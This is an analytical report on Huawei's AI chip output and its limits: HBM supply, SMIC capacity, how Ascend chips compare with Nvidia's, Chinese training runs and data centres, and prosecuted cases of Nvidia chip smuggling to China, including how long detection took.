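HBM is the part China lacks most. The United States announced HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. In those four weeks Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million foreign stacks in total.

Epoch AI estimates how many of these stacks were left for 2026. It assumes Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei built about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If a fifth of the packages failed, that used up 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

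Smuggled HBM is the least certain part of the estimate. Patel and colleagues reported that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, had supplied HBM to China by attaching it to non-working chips, and they believed their reporting had stopped this. Epoch AI treats unusual rises in the two companies' revenue as sales of smuggled HBM and estimates the amount of memory sold by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. By this method, it estimates that HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, and that HBM smuggled in 2026 supplied 80,000 chips of a newer type. A distributor's revenue can rise for many other reasons, and Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

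The stockpile will probably run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on smuggling and Chinese producers. The main one of these is CXMT, which makes DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked to make HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will grow to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI also includes a smaller company, XMC, at a tenth of CXMT's output.

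Epoch AI treats these numbers as the rates reached at the end of each year, and assumes that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. A chip finished in December 2026 therefore contains memory from a wafer that CXMT started in July, when capacity was still well below 30,000. Together, these two assumptions cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, a larger effect than any other choice in that part of the model.

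CXMT may not be on this path. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM in its chips. If this is right, either CXMT is behind schedule or more of Huawei's memory is foreign than Epoch AI assumes.

### Output in 2026

Huawei has made its HBM go further by reserving it for the 950DT. The 950PR uses slower memory, probably similar to phone memory, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. This suits the 950PR to the first stage of answering a query, when the chip reads the prompt, because that stage takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory and so depends less on memory speed. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips each supply of memory supports in 2026. The last column counts each 950 as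 half an H100e and assigns the rest of Huawei's total to the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14% of the compute. If CXMT and XMC supplied nothing in 2026, Huawei's output would fall to 760,000 H100e. Chips with foreign HBM provide 43%, most of which depends on a stockpile Huawei cannot replace.

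The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report on what Huawei expects to ship. By the same analysis, Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei makes no more than 6% as much compute as Nvidia. At the central estimate, the chips Huawei makes in a year could still carry out five training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once, if they worked well together.

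### Output in 2028 and 2030

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI splits the hundredfold gap into two factors. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM, down from 73 times in 2026, and would get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times. The weakness of Huawei's chips will therefore matter more as China's memory supply improves.

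The 1% leaves out chips from designers other than Huawei and chips with slower memory. Epoch AI assumes that other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, will get 35% of CXMT's HBM by 2028. If they turned it into compute as efficiently as Huawei, China's total would be about 1.4 million H100e. If Huawei made another 750,000 chips with slower memory in 2028, each twice as fast as a 950PR, the total would reach about 2.2 million H100e. That would be twice China's 2026 output, but only about 2% of Nvidia's.

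If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied it, its output would reach about 11 million H100 equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

Huawei can also choose how much memory to put in each chip. The Ascend 960 will have 288 gigabytes, three times as much as the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, but will be only about twice as fast. The extra memory helps run large models but uses up scarce HBM. If Huawei put half as much memory in each chip, the same HBM supply would be enough for twice as many chips, and the estimate in H100e would double.

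Epoch AI has only a rough estimate for 2030. It assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e. The wafer assumption is generous, as some analysts expect 1.4 million a month. Extra memory accounts for only part of the increase from 1 million H100e in 2028. The rest comes from the Ascend 980, which would get about three times as much compute from each gigabyte of memory as the 960. Huawei has not published the 980's specifications, so Epoch AI extrapolated them from earlier generations.

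Logic dies might also run short in this case. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by 20%. If the 980 therefore gets 20% more compute than the 950 from the same area of silicon, 12 to 18 million H100e would take about 65,000 to 100,000 wafers a month at the yields in the first table. That is about all of the advanced capacity forecast for SMIC in 2027. SMIC could make enough dies with higher yields or new factories, but it would no longer have spare capacity.

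In the optimistic case, the compute Huawei makes in 2030 would equal 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. It would be only 3–4% of Nvidia's 2030 output if Nvidia's production grows as fast from 2028 to 2030 as Epoch AI expects it to grow from 2026 to 2028. The whole world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Huawei would still be making most of that amount every year. A cut-off would leave China far behind the United States but with ample compute to build systems that an agreement might forbid.

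### Huawei's faster roadmap and its stacked chips

In September 2025 Huawei planned to launch the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025). A year later it moved up the main version of the 960, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027. A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter of that year, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Each generation should be about twice as fast as the last.

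While memory is the limit, launching a chip earlier does not necessarily add computing power. The HBM in one Ascend 960 would be enough for three of the smaller 950DTs, which together are about 1.5 times as fast as the 960. Huawei's customers are already competing for supplies. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage, and that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in one data centre. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production in 2026. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Huawei estimates that its Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China but has no plans for large exports because it cannot meet demand at home.

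Huawei is also designing its own HBM. According to another iXBT article, *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), it plans to present a design that stacks and bonds whole memory wafers. This could give the Ascend 960 more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's B300, but the bonding requires great precision, which may lower yields and raise costs. A better design also would not increase the number of memory wafers.

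In the longer term, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its name for splitting a logic circuit across two or more dies and stacking them so that signals have less distance to travel. Huawei already mass-produces a phone chip of this kind and claims it fits 53.5% more transistors in a given area, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

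This density is the number of transistors in all the layers divided by the area of one layer. SMIC still has to print every layer, so LogicFolding makes each chip more powerful without getting much more compute out of a wafer. Stacking is also much harder with large dies. Both dies in a stack have to work, and at the yields above, half the pairs of phone dies would work but only about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies would. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip. Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip.

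### Forecasts that missed

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both estimate Huawei's output alone at about 800,000. In December, McGuire used 400,000 as his central estimate and included 800,000 only as an aggressive assumption. The higher estimates include chips with TSMC dies, which the Commerce Department may not have meant to count. But a gap of 600,000 chips shows that outsiders are far from being able to draw up an inventory without China's help.

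Most forecasts for 2026 were also too low, if Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is right. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies of all types, according to a Bloomberg report cited in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Current Ascends use two dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips. McGuire's central figure was 1 million. Patel and colleagues expected fewer than a million unless China obtained more foreign HBM, and only 250,000 to 300,000 using HBM from CXMT.

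They were nearly right about CXMT, at least by Epoch AI's model. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei later planned half its chips around it. They also expected the stockpile to run out sooner. Both times they underestimated how well Huawei could work around a shortage, and forecasts for 2028 that count only Chinese HBM could easily be wrong for the same reason.

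Forecasts of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's have held up better. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, equal to 4% of Nvidia's compute. Epoch AI estimates fewer chips but nearly the same percentage, so a large error in the number of chips can leave the conclusion about who is ahead unchanged.

### How controls move the dates

Controls on HBM currently limit China's chip production most. Without them, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, according to Patel and colleagues. This is equivalent to about 4 million H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output. Beijing apparently reached a similar conclusion, because in trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography.

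During the four-week delay before compliance became compulsory in December 2024, Samsung sent 7 million stacks, enough for about 700,000 910Cs even after packaging losses. That is about 550,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026.

Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly. CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to lose access. When the United States adds a restriction, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to place rush orders. A ban on new tools would have little effect on output in 2027. It would have more effect by 2028, because the estimate for that year assumes CXMT will have more than tripled its HBM capacity in two years. At that pace, capacity doubles about every 14 months, so a delay of about 14 months would halve the number of AI chips Huawei could make with Chinese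 HBM in a given year.

A ban on servicing would take effect sooner because it would affect machines already in Chinese factories. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from selling immersion machines to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and two other Chinese companies, and from servicing the ones they have. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026, according to bin.ua, but it had not become law by mid-October. The Vanguard USA reports that ASML's finance chief has argued the bill would push China to build its own tools. He has a commercial interest in opposing it, but China has already started building them, and the 25 immersion machines it plans to finish by the end of 2027 would be far more useful to SMIC and CXMT if ASML stopped servicing their existing ones.

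## Judging what Chinese chips can do in practice

The value of Huawei's output depends on how fast its chips run trained models and whether thousands of them can work together for weeks to train a new one. There is fairly good evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can run large models. Several Chinese companies also say they have trained large models on domestic chips. The best of these claims are plausible, but they come mostly from the companies themselves, and the models are not among the world's strongest.

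### Ascend and Nvidia, chip for chip

The table compares both versions of the Ascend 950 with the H100 and the B300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Peak speed, 4-bit | 2 | 2 | none | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
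| Memory (GB) | 128 | 96 or 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Price | unknown | $20,000 | $31,000 | $40,000 |

The prices are rough. Epoch AI assumed the 950DT's price, and the H100's is based on 16 of them costing $500,000 in 2025. At these prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT but has the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%, so the bandwidth comparison may be out of date. If the $20,000 is the old price, the B300 now has 60% more bandwidth per dollar than the 950DT.

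Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth matters more depends on how often a chip can reuse a number it has fetched from memory. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and applying it to one token (a word or part of a word) takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A 950DT could do 250 operations in the time it needs to read one byte. When it generates text for a single user, it does only two and then waits for the next byte. It would have to serve about 125 users at once before arithmetic became the limit, and a 950PR would have to serve more than 300. When a chip reads a prompt or trains a model, it can use each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic is the limit.

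Huawei is therefore furthest behind in training and closest in generating text. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the GB300, a B300 sold with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor, runs models about three times as fast as a 950DT and trains them eight to ten times as fast. The training gap is larger than the fivefold gap in peak speed because Cunningham expects Ascends to lose more time to communication and failures. These figures are modelled estimates, and measurements could differ.

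In the same analysis, a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, and the older 910C uses three times as much. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly treated four Huawei chips as equal to one Nvidia chip. By Cunningham's estimates, this ratio is about right for running models but much too generous to Huawei for training.

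### Joining weak chips into large systems

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips, and each can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others even when all are sending at once. Between racks, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes per second per chip, so developers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical links between the racks. Its network is non-blocking and gives each chip 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. On paper, the system provides about 290 H100e of computing power, compared with 180 for a rack of B300s. Huawei therefore gets about 60% more computing power in one fast network, but uses more than five times as many chips.

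The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips with a combined computing power of about 4,100 H100e, equal to 23 Nvidia racks. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network of this size, so it uses a hierarchy: 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a chip in another pod has to pass through several links shared with many other chips.

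Huawei advertises a link speed of 1 terabyte per second per chip (one way). A chip can put data into the network at that rate, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. For one half of the SuperPoD to send to the other half at full speed, the links between them would have to carry about 4,100 terabytes per second. If they carried a quarter of that, each chip would get 250 gigabytes per second, less than in the CloudMatrix. Huawei has not published the capacity of these links, so outsiders cannot tell how well the SuperPoD would handle a large training run.

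This design suits running some models. Many recent ones are mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. A developer can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip has fewer weights to hold and read. The messages between chips are then frequent but tiny, so a slow link matters less. Training is harder because all the chips have to exchange updates after every step, and one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Optical links also fail more often than copper ones.

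Huawei claims 800 gigabytes per second between racks, against 200 for Nvidia, according to Live Science's *Computing architecture could make a million AI chips work as one*. Both numbers are twice Epoch AI's, probably because they include traffic in both directions. On paper, the fourfold advantage holds, at least for the CloudMatrix. Huawei also says its design will eventually let a million chips work as one computer, which nobody has tried.

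In September 2026 Huawei said that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its large systems and that the 950 SuperPoD was in large-scale commercial use, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). Yet the first cluster of 950DTs began operating only in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost about $150 million. At $20,000 per chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, fewer than one full SuperPoD needs. The systems already in use may contain 950PRs, but there has been little time to test Huawei's newest hardware on a long training run.

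### CANN and CUDA

Software translates a model into instructions for the chips, assigns work to each chip and schedules the exchange of data between them. Nvidia's software is called CUDA and Huawei's is called CANN. Good software can improve performance more than a new generation of chips. In a SemiAnalysis test cited by Epoch AI, the same type of Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another.

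Huawei's CANN software, first released in 2018, is still far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman described the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs, poorly documented and unstable. Nvidia's lead also sustains itself, because the companies that train the largest models use its chips and find the weak points in its software, which gives Nvidia the chance to fix them. Code written for Nvidia chips did not run on earlier Ascend chips because they took instructions in a different form. The Ascend 950 has extra circuits to handle Nvidia's form.

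Engineers at China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, designed a model around the Ascend 910C instead of adapting one designed for Nvidia chips, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. The company says that using 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones made training about 10% faster, and that changing how the work was divided among the chips added another 16%. A developer has to find such gains separately for each kind of chip.

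Epoch AI thinks export controls could help CANN catch up, because they push Chinese developers to use Ascend chips and report problems. Huawei has published much of CANN's code, so developers can also make fixes themselves.

### Running models on Chinese chips

In 2025 DeepSeek still generated most of its text on Western hardware, according to Patel and colleagues. That may be changing. In the leaked transcript, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been promised about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the work went to the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model, or 3 to 5 trillion if most went to the larger version. DeepSeek's paying customers use an estimated 3 to 10 trillion a day. The chips could plausibly handle most or all of that traffic, though these figures don't show how DeepSeek actually uses them.

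The developer MiniMax has published measurements in which its new model M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT while giving every user 100 tokens per second, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. MiniMax says this matches smaller models on the GB300, but the models differ and MiniMax optimised M4 for Chinese chips, so the comparison does not show that the chips are equally good. If the figures are right, the 950DT can run a model with 2.7 trillion parameters (weights) at a commercially useful speed. M4 uses 66 billion of these parameters for each token.

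### Training runs, from failure to LongCat

Training has several stages, and companies often don't specify which one they mean in their announcements. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, usually takes the most computing and is the hardest to keep running. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. In much of post-training, the model generates answers that are then scored. This is close to ordinary use, so it suits Ascend chips better than pre-training does.

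The best-known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. The failure is evidence about the chips and software of that time, and weaker evidence about what Huawei can do now.

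DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in April 2026, is better but vague evidence for Huawei. Reuters reported that Ascends did some of the training, but nobody has said which stage. In June the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, adjusting all its weights (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). A Huawei-led team did that work, so the result does not show how DeepSeek trained the original. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were struggling with training. In September, leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia for training, according to The Straits Times.

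China Telecom is more specific. Its technical paper states that it pre-trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. The computing needed for pre-training is roughly

training FLOP = 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

If China Telecom used 35 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the training run took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster could do that in about three weeks at 30% utilisation, so the claim is easy to believe, but the run was small by the standards of the leading companies.

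The largest claimed run is the one for LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters from the delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips and over 35 trillion tokens. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token, so the formula gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cunningham checked whether Meituan's claim was consistent. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests that Meituan used the older 910B or something similar. Cunningham assumed 30% utilisation, allowed for time lost to failures, and estimated that the run would take about 1.7 million chip-days, which fits Meituan's report. With 50,000 chips, that would be about 33 days.

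This is an outsider's check of the arithmetic, and Meituan could still have misstated the facts. The company has not published how long the run took, what utilisation it achieved or how often machines failed. It does say it never had to return to an earlier state of the model because of an error. In independent tests, LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, far below the best models.

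If the claim is true, LongCat used ten times the computing at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, so chips that are poor by Nvidia's standards are good enough to break a strict cap. They may also be good enough to train stronger models. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train, and that 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that much computing in 90 days. That is less than a tenth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But the developer would need many more chips for experiments, because the final run may take a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model.

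### Horinger, building by building

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest known AI data centres. Epoch AI published a report on it on 6 November 2026. In a shorter version, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) explain how they estimated the campus's computing power from satellite images.

The number and size of the cooling units on the buildings' roofs show how much heat they can remove, and therefore roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings have enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. In some satellite images, the cooling tower fans have coloured "ghosts" because they were turning when the picture was taken. This and other signs indicate that three of the four buildings are operating. The power estimate is consistent with a 304-megawatt substation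 and 230 megawatts of backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also assumes that 76% of the rack space is in use, which is the figure for the whole district. These assumptions give about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

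At the 40% utilisation assumed for a large training run, 81,000 H100e deliver about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is half the compute needed for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or enough for 250 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

Real utilisation is probably lower. Huawei reported about 30% for its own Pangu Ultra model, after tuning the training run on roughly 6,000 Ascends. Horinger has almost twenty times as many chips, spread across three buildings, and chips in larger clusters spend more time waiting for one another. Failures also interrupt training, and Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40–75% of the time. With 30% utilisation during that time, Horinger would deliver between 0.75 × 10²⁶ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 11 to 20 months. The campus also seems to serve many customers, so a single developer could not easily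 use all of it.

A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, would lose even more by using 910Cs. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format used in training. Epoch AI counts each 910C as 0.76 H100e by comparing the chips at 16 bits, so a 910C is worth about 0.38 of an H100 in an 8-bit training run.

Horinger could still do harm under a strict cap, because even at the lowest of these rates it could complete 75 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months.

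Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times as much as Horinger. Colossus 2 uses 0.85 kilowatts per H100e and Horinger uses 2.1, so Huawei's chips need about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same peak speed. A data centre's electricity use is therefore a poor guide to its computing power when its chips are Chinese. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 on a data centre of about 1 gigawatt for the developer Z.AI. If its chips were like Horinger's, it would hold about 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Such a site is also weak evidence about training, because its owner could use it entirely to run models rather than train them.

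Cottier and Bye think that Huawei's campus in Wuhu and VNET's site in Ulanqab may match or slightly exceed Horinger in size. DeepSeek plans a site for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, also in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That site, where DeepSeek intends to run its models, would be of similar size, at about 80,000 H100e. Horinger should reach 104,000 H100e when its fourth building opens, probably in December 2026, and 141,000 in early 2028 with a new building full of Ascend 950s.

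### Proof of a frontier model trained on Chinese chips

More announcements are likely. Alibaba says it is training its next models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and that most of its future models will depend entirely on domestic chips, according to VietTimes. A developer would have to offer more evidence than Meituan has to show that a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, was built entirely on Chinese chips.

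A developer that says it trained a leading model on Chinese chips would have to publish the type and number of chips, their utilisation, the length of the run and the number of training tokens. Outsiders could then estimate the FLOP from the model and its training data, and compare that with an estimate from the chips, their utilisation and the length of the run. They could also look for a site with enough power that was operating in those months. Independent tests would have to place the model among the best, since a weak model can also use a great deal of computing.

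Auditors could go further and repeat part of the run. Meituan says its software gives the same result each time it repeats a calculation. If so, an auditor could take a copy of the model saved during training, run the next few hundred steps on the same kind of chip, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Nvidia chips would probably round some numbers differently, so an exact match would be strong evidence that the developer used the chips it named.

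The audit would have to cover the developer's experiments and post-training as well as the final training run. A company that pre-trained its model on Ascend chips would still depend on American hardware if it had used Nvidia chips rented abroad to find the right design.

Someone would also have to open the chips and look for foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. To show that China could train a frontier model after a complete cut-off, a developer would have to train one on chips with dies from SMIC and memory from a Chinese company such as CXMT.

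## How restricted chips reach China, and what detects them

Leading Chinese developers still do most of their training on Nvidia chips, some of which entered China in breach of American law. Smuggling cases usually become public months or years after the chips have been shipped. This delay matters as much for an inventory as the number of chips, because the owner of a hidden cluster can finish a forbidden training run before inspectors know the cluster exists.

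### From the server builder to the Chinese buyer

The route that prosecutors describe starts with an ordinary sale. Nvidia supplies chips to a server maker, which sells the servers to a customer outside China, often in Southeast Asia. The customer may be a front company that exists mainly on paper, or a cloud company with real data centres. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other businesses, sends the servers on, and brokers deliver them to the Chinese buyer. Some schemes skip one or more of these steps.

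Until November 2026, the first leg was usually legal if the exporter was truthful about the servers' final destination. The United States required no licence to ship this hardware to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. The diversion happens on the second leg, where no American customs officer is present. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. On a $100 million order, intermediaries could make $50 million to $100 million before costs.

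### What prosecutors allege and what courts have settled

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian server maker. Prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to divert to China about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. The court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026, two days after prosecutors filed it, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The accused are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

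The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to a front company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as sent to China, all in April and May 2025, but also alleges that most of Company-1's servers went there. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two, Liaw and Chang, are still allegations. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, but there seems to have been no verdict by early December. Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator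 pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The same article names Alibaba as the recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies.

Nobody has been charged in the second-largest case. Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips, mostly B200s, would amount to about 111,000 H100e. They may be in China, but they may also be in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

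US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Listed companies need a licence to buy American goods, and it is usually refused. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the official notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any took place. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

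Taiwan has brought its own charges over a newer chip, the B300. It indicted nine people, according to Tom's Hardware, and they reportedly include Nvidia employees (Dent, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, 24 August 2026). Nvidia announced the B300 in March 2025, so the shipments were at most 17 months old when the charges came.

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million of servers with A100 and H100 chips to China in 2023 and 2024, using paperwork that named customers in Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. With eight chips per server, that is about $35,000 per chip, and at that price $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. The total in H100 equivalents is probably lower,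 because the A100 is slower. Lui faces more than 20 years in prison if convicted on all three counts, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

The case of Alan Hao Hsu, from the Houston area, led to the first conviction for diverting AI chips, according to the US attorney there. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to a scheme involving $160 million of H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the authorities kept about $100 million worth from leaving, which would leave roughly $60 million. According to Hsu's plea deal, 1,776 chips reached China. At the price in the Lui case, they would have cost about $62 million, which is consistent with that remainder.

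| Case | Alleged or admitted shipments | First arrest or charges | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 2024–2025 | March 2026 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | Imports from 2023 to 2025 | None | Blacklisted, under criminal investigation |
| Taiwan (B300) | 2025 or later | August 2026 | Indicted |
| Lui | 2023–2024 | October 2026 | Indicted |
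| Hsu | October 2024 to May 2025 | May 2025 | Convicted |

### How long detection takes

In the Lui case, at least 21 months passed between the last alleged shipment and the arrest. Prosecutors describe a single order of 27 servers, which hold 216 H100s. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, these could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in four and a half months. Scher and colleagues would ban training at that level, and a buyer could have broken such a ban about four times before the arrest.

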